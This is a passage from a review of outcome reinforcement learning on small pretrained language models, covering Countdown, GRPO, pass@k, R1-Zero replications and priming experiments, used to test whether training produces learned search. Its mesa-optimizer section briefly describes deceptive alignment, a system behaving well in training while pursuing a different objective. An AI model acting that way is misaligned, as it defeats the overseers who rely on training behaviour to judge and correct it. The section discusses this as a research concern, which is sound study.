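# Outcome Reinforcement Learning on Small Pretrained Language Models as a Test of Learned Search

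## What learned search is and how outcome reward training works

Outcome reinforcement learning trains language models on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes an attempt, the program checks only the final answer, and the training algorithm makes the text of successful attempts more likely and the text of failed attempts less likely. Since 2025, researchers have applied the method to small pretrained language models, most with a few billion weights or fewer, on arithmetic and logic puzzles. After training, many of these models write out a candidate solution, check it, drop it and write another, although the reward does not depend on those steps.

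This interests AI safety researchers because it bears on an older question about when ordinary training produces a network that searches for its answers, as a chess program does, rather than one that reaches them by fixed rules. Toy networks, which researchers train from scratch on one game or puzzle, are easy to study but unlike the systems that prompt the question. Those systems are frontier models, the most capable ones from the large AI companies, and outsiders cannot retrain them or see their training data. Small pretrained models are more like frontier models than toy networks are, and they are easier for outsiders to study than frontier models.

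A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far. It generates an answer by repeatedly drawing a token and appending it to the text. Pretraining fits the model's predictions to a vast body of text by gradient descent, which adjusts the network's weights in many small steps. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages that usually follow, which are supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate chosen examples, and then reinforcement learning. The base model is the model before the reinforcement learning under study.

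### Learned search and a Countdown puzzle

Learned search is a procedure, acquired in training, that generates candidate solutions, evaluates them against a goal and uses the result to choose what to try or output next. *Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022) applies the term to search algorithms that gradient descent finds, rather than ones that programmers write. Its clearest examples of search are handwritten: Monte Carlo tree search, which chess and Go programs use to look ahead, and A*, which finds routes. Natural selection and gradient descent also have search-like properties, but people disagree on whether they count as search. The candidates need not look like solutions. For example, a strong chess player may go through the threats on the board, which any good plan has to meet, without ever listing a complete plan.

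The puzzle Countdown is a simpler example. It comes from a television game in which contestants receive six numbers and combine them by arithmetic to reach a target. Researchers mostly use three or four numbers. *(The Final) Countdown* (Alliot, 2015) reports that the numbers round has run in France since 1972 and on Britain's Channel 4 since 1982.

*The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (Lee, Sun and colleagues, 2025) includes its trained model's output for the numbers 20, 14 and 40 with the target 28. The model tried 40 − 14 − 20, 40 − 14 + 20, 40 + 14 − 20 and 40 + 14 + 20, in that order, and marked each "not 28". It then wrote 40 × 14 / 20 = 560 / 20 = 28, marked it "this works" and gave it as its answer. In the first attempt, the model calculated 40 − 14 − 20 as −10 instead of 6. The verdict was still correct because neither number is 28, and a reward that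 depends on the final answer does not penalize the error.

Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, represent the puzzle as a search tree. At each step the player picks two of the available numbers, applies one of the four operations and puts the result in their place. Four numbers make six pairs, so there are 6 × 4 first moves. Three numbers then remain, which make three pairs and 3 × 4 moves, and the last two numbers allow 1 × 4. The tree therefore has

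(6 × 4)(3 × 4)(1 × 4) = 24 × 12 × 4 = 1,152

paths, the figure that Qin and colleagues give. This count takes each pair in one order only. If 20 − 14 and 14 − 20 were separate moves, and likewise for division, each pair would allow six moves and the total would be 3,888. Six numbers, as on television, give 2,764,800 paths by the original rule.

The puzzle with 20, 14 and 40 is much smaller, with 12 × 4 = 48 paths. Three of them end at 28: multiply 40 by 14 and divide by 20, divide 40 by 20 and multiply by 14, or divide 20 by 14 and divide 40 by the result. All three are the same expression rearranged. A computer can search a tree like this in an instant, but a solver with only one guess needs luck or insight. Either way, checking a proposed answer takes one line of arithmetic. The puzzle is a convenient test of search because an answer takes more work to find than to check.

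### Written search, internal search and rules of thumb

Written search is learned search that a model carries out in its chain of thought, the text it generates before its answer. In the five lines above, each line contains a candidate and a verification, which checks the result against the conditions of the problem and determines whether another line follows. The model started over each time. Backtracking in the stricter sense means abandoning a partial solution and returning to an earlier point. For example, a solver who has reached 54 from 40 + 14 and sees that no operation with 20 turns 54 into 28 goes back to 40 and 14 and multiplies them instead.

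Internal search is learned search that a model carries out in its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes each token, rather than in the text it writes. Most language models are transformers, which pass information upward through a fixed stack of layers. NicholasKees and janus point out that this strictly limits the number of successive steps behind any one token. A subroutine that has to run several times, such as one that evaluates candidates, would also need a separate copy in each layer where it runs. Some looking ahead is still possible within this limit. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) gives a construction in which a transformer with k layers looks 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead in a graph, or 9 steps for 6 layers and 129 for 10. The proof covers one construction on one kind of problem, so it gives little evidence of how much of this depth a model trained on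 ordinary text uses to look ahead.

Generating text loosens the limit, because each new token brings another pass through all the layers, with the text so far serving as memory. A model can also do part of the search in writing and part in its activations. Qin and colleagues trained small models on written searches with one intermediate step removed. These models did better than models trained on the complete searches, which suggests that they carried out the missing step in their activations.

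A learned rule of thumb can reach the same answer without comparing candidates. In the example, 40 is twice 20 and 28 is twice 14. A network that has learned to respond to such ratios could output 40 × 14 / 20 at once. *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares this to a chess grandmaster with one second to move, who relies on habits shaped by years of explicit search but does not search in that second. The post also cites AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that normally combines a neural network with a handwritten tree search. Without the tree search, the network reached a rating of 3055, above the best human players. Strong performance on a problem that seems to require search is therefore weak evidence that the network searches.

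A correct expression with no working could come from internal search or a rule of thumb, so the final answer alone cannot show which the model used. Written working is better evidence but still incomplete. Lee and colleagues note a growing body of work in which chains of thought fail to reflect the computation inside the model. For instance, a model might settle on the answer early and write the failed attempts before it out of stylistic habit. To rule this out, researchers have to alter the text or the activations and see whether the answer changes.

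The boundary may also be blurred in the networks themselves. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* predicts that real models will contain messy stacks of heuristics with search-like parts rather than a clean, identifiable tree search. If so, a yes-or-no answer to whether a model searches would be misleading, and it would be more useful to measure how much a given output depends on comparing alternatives.

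### Mesa-optimizers

The safety interest in learned search goes back to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches through possible weights. If the network it produces is also an optimizer, they call that network a mesa-optimizer, from the Greek for "below". They contrast this with a network of "highly-tuned heuristics", which does no optimizing itself because all of it happened during training.

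The definition is based on a system's internal mechanism, regardless of its behaviour. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well, but it runs no search itself; its designer did that. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Evan Hubinger defended this choice by arguing that it is hard to estimate how likely training is to produce an optimizer without saying what an optimizer looks like inside. *Selection vs Control* observes that the definition covers processes that select among candidates but excludes controllers such as thermostats, which steer towards a result without comparing alternatives.

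Inner alignment is the problem of making a mesa-optimizer's own objective match the one it was trained on. Researchers who study it want to know when training produces mesa-optimizers, because the two objectives need to agree only on the training data. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to seek doors or to seek red things, and both score perfectly until the doors are blue. An agent that searches for red things would then pursue the wrong objective competently, because its abilities would carry over to the new setting. In the case that worries researchers most, deceptive alignment, a capable system behaves well in training without sharing the training objective. They also worry that optimization could arise where nobody intended it. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) restates the concern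 in current terms and adds that mesa-optimizers could arise from next-word prediction as well as from reinforcement learning. If researchers knew which tasks, models and training methods favour mesa-optimizers, they could predict the problem or avoid it.

A Countdown experiment addresses only half of this definition. It can show that training produced a procedure for comparing candidates, but it can show much less about objectives. The prompt gives the target number and the reward checks for the same number, so a model has little opportunity to pursue anything else. It is also unclear whether written search counts as "internal", because the candidates are in the text and only the mechanism that proposes and judges them is in the weights. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* treats such cases as relevant anyway. It argues that safety depends on whether a system can make long plans, and that a model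 that can write to a scratchpad or a database can plan further than one confined to its activations.

### From toy networks to frontier models

The clearest example of a mesa-optimizer so far is a toy model, a recurrent network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. A recurrent network feeds its activations back into itself at each step. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes this network's planning mechanism and presents the network as proof that mesa-optimizers which act in an environment exist. The paper also says it is unresolved whether modern AI agents internally optimize a goal. The Sokoban result may not settle that question, for three reasons.

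Frontier models start from broad pretraining, and a pretrained model may already have a planning mechanism before reinforcement learning begins. If a network starts with random weights instead, training on the task must have built any planning mechanism it ends up with. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave mathematics questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose training recipe many of the small-scale experiments copy. The base model produced phrases such as "wait" and "let's check if we made an error" before any reinforcement learning. Shen and colleagues explain that reinforcement learning on language models always starts from a pretrained model because one with random weights has so many possible outputs that it almost never earns a reward.

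Frontier models can also write intermediate steps, while the Sokoban network can plan only in its activations. Writing out candidates in a chain of thought may weaken the pressure to develop internal search or change the form it takes. Finally, frontier models train on many tasks at once, while a network trained on a single task can rely on any shortcut that works for that task. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* doubts for reasons like these that findings about search in toy models will transfer, and compares the attempt to studying how babies move their hands to learn how adults would plan to take over the world. One commenter replied that researchers who understand neither case should still start with the simple one.

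Like frontier models, small pretrained models use pretraining and a chain of thought, and often the same training algorithm. Like toy models, they are trained on a narrow task with checkable answers and are small enough for a university group to repeat the training and inspect the weights. Lee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, an Alibaba model with about three billion weights, on Countdown alone because they wanted its outputs to become less varied. The model came to write every attempt in the same format, so they could find the exact token at which it judged a candidate solution and examine the activations there. The outputs of a frontier model that answers all kinds of questions are not this regular.

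Researchers who use a ready-made model do not know exactly what it was trained on. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, argue that with opaque pretraining data, researchers cannot establish which skills a base model already had, and so cannot isolate what reinforcement learning added. This concern applies particularly to the Qwen models. Liu and colleagues found that the mathematical versions of Qwen2.5 scored about 60% higher with no prompt template than with the usual four worked examples, and suspect that the pretraining data included questions joined to their answers. Some groups therefore write the pretraining data themselves and train very small models on it, so they know what the model started with, but they lose the breadth of real text.

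### Outcome reward and GRPO

An outcome reward depends on the final answer, not on the steps that led to it. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) write it as r = V(x, y), where x is the problem, y is the full text of the attempt, and V is a program that returns 1 if the final answer is exactly correct and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the model to raise the average r over problems and attempts. In Countdown, V must evaluate the final expression and confirm that it uses the permitted numbers. Experimenters often add a reward for format. Lee and colleagues, for example, rewarded the model for placing its chain of thought between two markers.

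The main alternative to outcome reward is to score each reasoning step. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the GRPO algorithm, compared the two and got better results from scoring steps. Outcome reward is still more informative for a test of learned search, because an experimenter who rewards particular steps partly decides what the model will learn.

GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, compares each attempt's reward with the mean reward of a group of attempts at the same problem. The difference is the attempt's advantage:

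advantage = reward − mean reward of the group

Suppose a model makes four attempts at the puzzle with 20, 14 and 40, and only one succeeds, ending in 40 × 14 / 20. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25. The successful attempt has an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = +0.75, and each failure has an advantage of 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. The algorithm then changes the weights to make the tokens of the successful attempt more probable in their contexts and those of the failures less probable. It limits how much one update can change these probabilities.

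Every token in an attempt receives the same advantage. If the successful attempt is the five-line text that Lee and colleagues print, the four rejected candidates and the faulty subtraction receive the same +0.75 as the line that solved the puzzle. An outcome reward can therefore strengthen written search without rewarding search directly, because texts that try several candidates end in a correct answer more often than texts that try one. It also strengthens useless habits that happen to accompany correct answers.

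The original version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the example, the standard deviation is 0.43, so the advantages become +1.73 and −0.58. Liu and colleagues recommend leaving this step out because it gives extra weight to problems that the model almost always solves or almost always fails. In a group of sixteen, the division raises a success's advantage from 0.94 to 3.87 if it is the only success, but only from 0.5 to 1 if there are eight.

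They also object to the original formula's division by the length of the attempt, which spreads the penalty for a wrong answer over all its tokens. An advantage of −0.25 penalizes each token of a 100-token failure ten times as much as each token of a 1,000-token failure, so wrong answers tend to grow longer. This matters for the study of search because researchers have often read growing length as a sign that a model is learning to reflect and try alternatives.

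When all the attempts in a group fail, or all succeed, each reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from that group. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) bases its whole analysis on this property. For example, in a four-number Countdown puzzle with a single winning path, a model that chose among the 1,152 paths at random would produce at least one success in only 0.35% of groups of four, and in 5.4% of groups of 64. Nearly all of the computing time would go to groups that don't contribute to learning. The base model therefore has to succeed now and then before training can make success common, and what it learned in pretraining largely determines how soon that happens.

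### Measuring the change with pass@k

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds anything to the base model, and most of the disagreement concerns a measure called pass@k. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct, so pass@1 is average accuracy. With a large k, it indicates which problems a model can solve at all, even if only rarely. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its expected pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

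Suppose a base model solves 50 of 100 problems with probability 0.05 per attempt and never solves the rest. Its pass@1 is 2.5%. Its pass@128 is 49.9%, because 128 attempts are almost certain to include a success on each of the 50 solvable problems. If reinforcement learning raises the success rate on those 50 problems to 0.6 and the model still never solves the others, pass@1 rises twelvefold to 30%, while pass@128 rises only to 50%. Researchers call this sharpening, meaning that training makes solutions the base model already produces more frequent without adding new ones.

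Reinforcement learning often improves accuracy with little or no gain in pass@k at larger k. *DeepSeekMath* reported early in 2024 that it made the majority answer among k samples correct more often but did not improve pass@k. Zhang and colleagues found higher pass@1 but unchanged pass@128 on problems within the difficulty range of their pretraining data. In Shen and colleagues' chess-playing language models, pass@1 kept rising while pass@16 stayed nearly flat in all but the smallest model. Yue and colleagues found that training sometimes lowered pass@k. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights beat its trained version by about 9 percentage points at k = 128.

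With many attempts, however, some correct answers are lucky. Yue and colleagues therefore read the chains of thought for the hardest problems that their models solved in GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. The base model had at least one sound chain for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Luck explains little there, but it matters more in Countdown, where a high pass@128 on small puzzles is almost no evidence of ability. Given 128 tries, a solver that picked paths at random would have a 99.97% chance of solving the puzzle with 20, 14 and 40, because 3 of the 48 paths win. With four numbers and one winning path among 1,152, the chance is still 10.5%.

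A flat pass@128 also leaves open whether a model has learned to search. A solver that writes one random path in the three-number puzzle and stops is right 6.25% of the time. If it instead writes five different paths, checks each correctly and reports any that works, it is right 28.6% of the time, even though its individual guesses are no better. Pass@1 more than quadruples, while pass@128 barely changes because it was already near its ceiling. The same two scores can also come from a model that has only become more likely to write a familiar solution at once. Distinguishing this from written search requires examining the text of the answers or comparing success rates at an equal number of candidates tried.

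## Replications on Countdown, arithmetic and logic puzzles

In early work on Countdown, a small model learned to write out searches from examples rather than from reward. For *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) ran twelve handwritten search strategies on four-number puzzles and recorded 500,000 searches as text. Each transcript listed the states visited, the checks against the target and the returns to earlier states. Only about 57% of the transcripts reached a solution. They trained a 250-million-parameter model from scratch on the transcripts. They trained a second model on the same puzzles with only a direct, correct solution to each.

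On puzzles with new sets of numbers, the model trained on searches solved 51.3% and the model trained on direct solutions solved 25.7%, although the searches contained fewer correct solutions (285,000 against 500,000). The search model could try many candidates in one answer, while the other could try only one. Gandhi and colleagues then trained the search model further with feedback on correctness. The resulting models solved 36% of the previously unsolved problems, including some that none of the handwritten strategies could solve.

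A small transformer can therefore carry out written search, and feedback on results can improve that search. The experiment could not show whether outcome reward would produce search in a model trained on ordinary text, because this model was trained only on searches.

### The DeepSeek-R1-Zero recipe

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), which describes training DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion weights, by reinforcement learning alone, without worked examples. DeepSeek prompted the model to write its reasoning and then its answer, each between its own markers. Training used GRPO for 10,400 steps, with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per step, or about 5.3 million attempts in total. One reward was for correctness, which simple programs determined by checking final answers to mathematics questions and running the model's code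 against test cases. A second reward of equal weight was only for following the format.

Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek estimates that the run cost $202,000 in processor rental.

The company also reports that the model came to reflect, verify and explore alternatives without being told to. Its evidence is that the count of ten words, chosen by three people, rose five- to sevenfold during training. The list includes "but", "however" and "check", which are also common in text where the writer isn't reconsidering anything. The answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, which would raise a raw count even if the model reflected no more often per token.

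The word "wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. *DeepSeek-R1* presents this as an "aha moment" and illustrates it with an answer in which the model interrupted its algebra with "Wait, wait. Wait." and started again. But DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, and it attributes a jump in both accuracy and answer length to that change. The spike in "wait" came at nearly the same time, so the higher limit may partly explain why it was so sudden.

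### Three small replications

Within about a week, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied the recipe to Countdown and multiplication in *TinyZero* for less than $30. They report that a Qwen2.5 base model with 3 billion weights developed search and self-verification "all on its own", while one with 0.5 billion failed to learn to reason. XYZ Labs' *Berkeley Researchers Replicate DeepSeek R1's Core Tech for Just $30*, a secondary account, puts the lower limit at 1.5 billion. The project consists of code, training logs and a short description, which doesn't include how often the 3-billion-weight model tried and checked candidates before training. "On its own" can therefore only mean that nobody supplied demonstrations during the reinforcement learning.

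Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) published a second replication, SimpleRL, the same week. They started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model with extra mathematics in its pretraining, and used 8,000 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems. They rewarded correct final answers and trained with PPO, an older algorithm related to GRPO that uses a second network to estimate the expected reward. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 30.2% to 48.8%. Supervised training on the same 8,000 examples reduced it to 26.5%, so exposure to the problems alone does not explain the gain. The group also reported self-reflection after "just a few training steps", which would be surprising if training had to build the behaviour from nothing.

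The third replication used puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. *Logic-RL* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Zoey says that Oliver is not a knight, and Oliver says that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave. If Zoey is a knight, then Oliver is a knave and both halves of his statement are false. But that makes the statement as a whole true, which is impossible for a knave. Zoey must therefore be a knave and Oliver a knight. Like Countdown, the puzzle is well suited to trying an assumption, checking it and dropping it if it fails. A puzzle with eight people has 2^8 = 256 possible assignments, so a random guess is right 0.4% of the time.

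Xie and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model for 3,600 steps on fewer than 5,000 logic puzzles with three to seven people. Average accuracy on puzzles with two to eight people rose from 19% to 89%. On puzzles with eight people, a size the model had not trained on, accuracy rose from 1% to 67%. The model also improved on problems from two American mathematics competitions, by 125% on the AIME and 38% on the AMC. These gains are relative, so a rise from 4% to 9% would count as 125%.

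Two features of the set-up make it a weaker test of where search comes from. First, the model was an instruct version, which already had supervised training on conversations, although a base version produced nearly identical training curves. Second, the reward depended on format as well as outcome. A correct answer earned 2 points, a wrong one lost 1.5 and an unreadable one lost 2, while the format added or subtracted 1. Under earlier versions of the format rules, the model skipped the reasoning or guessed repeatedly. The researchers tightened the rules until these responses were no longer rewarded, and so partly determined the form of the model's reasoning.

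Two months after SimpleRL, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) published a larger study, *SimpleRL-Zoo*, in which they trained ten base models from several families with the same settings. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to label the models' answers for backtracking, verification, enumeration of cases and subgoal setting. In the Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion weights, these behaviours were common at the start of training and barely changed. In Mistral-Small-24B, verification and backtracking rose from nearly 0% of answers to about 50%. Enumeration and verification also grew three- to fourfold in Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Math-7B.

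The Mistral result is the best evidence among these replications that outcome reward can make written search common where it was rare. The trained model also beat its base model by 13 to 30 percentage points at every k up to 128, which would not be expected from sharpening alone. Some of this gap may come from format, because the weaker base models often failed to stop after answering. The study also casts doubt on the idea that the method needs a model of some minimum size. The 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that failed on Countdown improved from 12.1% to 20.9% on mathematics, and its answers contained more verification.

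### Whether reflection appears suddenly

The phrase "aha moment" can mean either that reflection appears abruptly during training or that a model abruptly finds the right approach in the middle of an answer.

The smaller experiments give little support to the first claim. Xie and colleagues tracked words such as "check" and "verify" over 1,800 steps and found that their use grew slowly, without jumps, and that some self-reflection and verification was present by step 10. *SRPO* (2025) describes a run in which checking was rare at first and gradually increased. Liu and colleagues found self-reflection in nearly all the base models they examined, not only in DeepSeek-V3-Base. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) concludes from such cases that reflective behaviour is not enough to define an aha moment.

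In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) traced the word "wait" through the training histories of open models. They examined 18 reinforcement learning runs that started from base models that almost never wrote it. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but "wait" stayed below one occurrence per 20,000 tokens in 17 of the runs. Of 14 models given supervised fine-tuning on written reasoning, 13 adopted the word. In OLMo-3, a model with published training data, "wait" was rare after general pretraining. It appeared about four times per 1,000 tokens after mid-training, a later stage of next-token training on narrower data that included reasoning transcripts. Reinforcement learning then raised the rate to about twelve per 1,000.

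These findings concern the word "wait", but a model can reconsider without writing it. Kou and colleagues found almost no "wait" in the answers of the Mistral model from *SimpleRL-Zoo*, but the model may check its work in other words, such as "let's try another possibility", which appears in one of its published solutions. GPT-4o may also have mislabelled some answers. When Kou and colleagues had people label 60 sentences from OLMo-3, the estimated share of revisions rose from 1.3% to 15.9% over training. One automated judge's labels showed a fall from 26.0% to 12.9% on the same sentences, although a second judge's labels agreed with the human ones. The 50% figure for Mistral therefore needs checking against human labels.

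d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, tested the claim about single answers. They define a shift as a point where the model abandons one strategy for another. For a given problem, a saved version of the model has an aha moment if all earlier versions nearly always failed the problem, if those versions rarely shifted on it, and if

accuracy of attempts with a shift − accuracy of all attempts > δ

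where δ is a chosen threshold. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion weights and Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO. The smallest model trained on cryptic crosswords, mathematics and the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour, and the others on mathematics only. Every 50 steps, each model made eight attempts at every test problem at each of four levels of randomness. This produced more than a million answers, which GPT-4o then labelled for shifts.

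Shifts occurred in 6.3% of answers and did not become more helpful as training went on. Even under loose thresholds, formal aha moments made up less than 2% of cases. The 1.5-billion-parameter model was correct in 2.6% of answers with a shift and 16.4% of answers without one. This pooled comparison exaggerates the harm, because about five in six of the shifts came from Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved with or without a shift. In mathematics alone, 14.4% of answers with a shift were correct, compared with 32.7% of those without, while in crosswords shifted answers were correct more often, 20.1% of the time against 9.6%.

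Lower accuracy after a shift does not show that shifting hurts, because a model may shift mainly when an attempt is already going wrong, and accuracy might have been even lower without the shift. To measure the effect, researchers would have to continue the same partial answer with and without a shift. In a related test, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro prompted the 1.5-billion-parameter model to reconsider after it had answered. Its accuracy in mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%, although some of the gain could have come from the extra text rather than from reconsidering.

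The experiment is also weak evidence about models that have learned to search well, because training lasted at most 1,000 steps and raised the small model's mathematics score only from 31% to 35%. The labelling was also strict. In one comparison, it marked shifts in at most 0.25% of answers from DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero, while Kou and colleagues counted "wait" about three times per 1,000 tokens in a Qwen model trained on R1's output. The results are evidence against frequent sudden insights in small models, but they don't show whether routine trying and checking helps.

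### Benchmark problems in Qwen's pretraining data

Replications without controls typically report that accuracy rose and quote some reflective passages. They cannot show that training created the reflection unless the researchers also sampled the base model. They also cannot show that reflection caused the gain, because the model may have become better at arithmetic or at following the format during training. With only one run, researchers cannot tell how much the result depends on chance.

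The reliance on Qwen adds to these problems. TinyZero, the first SimpleRL study and Logic-RL all started from Qwen2.5 models. This choice was practical because GRPO needs some successful attempts, and Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 was the most likely of the families they tested to solve a problem at least once in eight attempts. A plain Llama model with 3 billion weights barely improved in their training until they pretrained it further on mathematics.

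Some of Qwen's success on benchmarks comes from memory. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the incomplete problems. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a benchmark released after Qwen2.5, both models completed 0% of the problems.

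This affects the transfer result in Logic-RL. The general Qwen2.5-7B model, closely related to the one Xie and colleagues trained, completed 34% of AMC problems and 13% of those from the 2024 AIME, while Llama completed none. Training on logic puzzles may have improved the model's recall of such problems as well as its reasoning about them. The puzzle scores are less likely to reflect recall because a program generated the puzzles. The same is true of Countdown, where the numbers are random, although the pretraining data could still have included worked examples of the game.

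### Gains from random and wrong rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and replaced the true reward with rewards that did not require a correct answer. Random rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for true rewards. Rewards for matching a wrong answer added 24.1 points, and rewards for format alone added 13.8. Other model families gained little or nothing from random rewards, and some got worse.

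A random reward carries no information about correctness, so on average it should raise each token's probability as often as it lowers it. *Spurious Rewards* attributes the gain to clipping, the rule by which GRPO limits the change from one update. With a limit of 20% either way, a token with probability 0.05 can move only to between 0.04 and 0.06. A token with probability 0.9 cannot fall below 0.72, but it can rise all the way to 1 because its upper limit would be 1.08. Random rewards therefore tend to strengthen whatever the model already does most often.

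One such habit in this model was reasoning in program code. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, a post by a co-author of the study, reports that the share of answers with code rose from about 65% to over 90% under spurious rewards, and accuracy rose with it. Code is not essential to the gain, however. In the first SimpleRL study, training with true rewards quickly reduced the same base model's use of code in its answers, and its accuracy still rose.

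Wu and colleagues attribute the gains to memory instead. They trained the same Qwen model on newly generated arithmetic expressions. The model improved steadily with correct rewards, did not improve reliably with random rewards, and quickly got worse with inverted rewards. This fits their explanation, but the new problems were of a different kind from those in MATH-500 as well as newer, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of memory. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) searches for layers that switch the model from reasoning to recall. It assumes that questions the model gets right only after training were leaked, which is part of what it tries to explain. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that its training data does not overlap with Qwen's. It finds that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens.

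Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object that many reported gains start from baselines that are too low, and that reinforcement learning should at least beat a prompt with a few worked examples. The published scores of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 support them:

| Study | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kou and colleagues | 16.9% | 76.0% | 59.1 |
| Shao and colleagues, true rewards | 49.4% | 78.5% | 29.1 |
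| Shao and colleagues, random rewards | 49.4% | 70.8% | 21.4 |
| Zeng and colleagues, first study | 52.4% | 77.2% | 24.8 |
| Zeng and colleagues, ten-model study | 63.6% | 80.2% | 16.6 |

With true rewards, the final scores differ by about four points, while the starting scores differ by almost 47. Most of the variation in the gains therefore comes from how each group prompted and sampled the untrained model. Liu and colleagues got scores of 0.0%, 50.6% and 69.0% from the untrained model by changing only the prompt template. The highest of these is within two points of the score after training with random rewards. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the team that ran the random-reward experiment, reports that an irrelevant prompt alone raised the score by 19.4%. Much of the gain from random rewards probably came from undoing the effect of an unsuitable prompt.

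The arithmetic experiment is the closest evidence for Countdown, because a program generates the problems in both. Only correct rewards helped in that experiment, which suggests that random rewards would not have taught the TinyZero model to solve puzzles. Random rewards might still have made it write more checks, if the base model already wrote them often. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to train the model on Countdown with random rewards and count the candidates it tries and checks before and after training.

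## Experiments that add or remove backtracking before reinforcement learning

To test whether a model's initial behaviors make reinforcement learning work, researchers change those behaviors and then run the same reinforcement learning on each version. Most use priming, a short stage of supervised training on chosen examples.

### Qwen and Llama under the same training

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, used the TinyZero code to train two base models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown. Half of the puzzles had three numbers and half had four. A correct answer earned 1 point and the correct format earned 0.1. They trained each model with PPO for 250 steps, with four attempts at each puzzle and at most 1,024 tokens per attempt.

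Both models started with similarly low accuracy. Around step 30, Qwen's answers became much longer and its accuracy climbed. It finished at about 60%. Llama finished at about 30%, which a model could reach by solving 60% of the three-number puzzles and none of the others.

To explain the gap, the group counted four behaviours in the models' answers: verification, backtracking (which in this study includes starting over), subgoal setting (naming an intermediate step to aim for) and backward chaining (reasoning from the target towards the given numbers). In the puzzle with 20, 14 and 40, a solver might chain backward by noting that 28 is 2 × 14, then set a subgoal of making 2 from 40 and 20.

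The group used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to count the four behaviours. The model received each answer four times, once for each behaviour, with examples of what to look for, and returned the number of distinct occurrences. The group then averaged these counts over answers. They report no comparison with human labels, which is a weakness given how much automated judges disagreed about revisions in OLMo-3. The counts are also per answer, so they tend to be higher for longer answers.

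Before training, Qwen used all four behaviours more than Llama did. It also used them more than Llama-3.1-70B, which has over twenty times as many weights, so size alone does not supply them. The larger Llama used the behaviours more than the small one but still rarely backtracked. During training, Qwen's verification and backtracking increased along with its accuracy, while Llama's stayed rare. (Late in training, Qwen also began to try candidates without writing a verdict on each.)

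This comparison cannot isolate the cause, because two models from different companies also differ in pretraining data and arithmetic skill. Gandhi and colleagues therefore changed the reasoning behaviors of a single model.

### Priming with chosen behaviours

The researchers had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet solve 1,200 Countdown puzzles, telling it which behaviours to use and forbidding the rest. This produced five datasets: one with only backtracking, three with backtracking and one other behaviour, and one with all four behaviours. They trained the base models on 1,000 examples from a dataset and kept 200 for evaluation. They then ran the same reinforcement learning as before.

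Llama improved substantially when primed with these examples, and it matched or exceeded Qwen. Every dataset included backtracking, so the experiment cannot show whether verification alone would have been enough.

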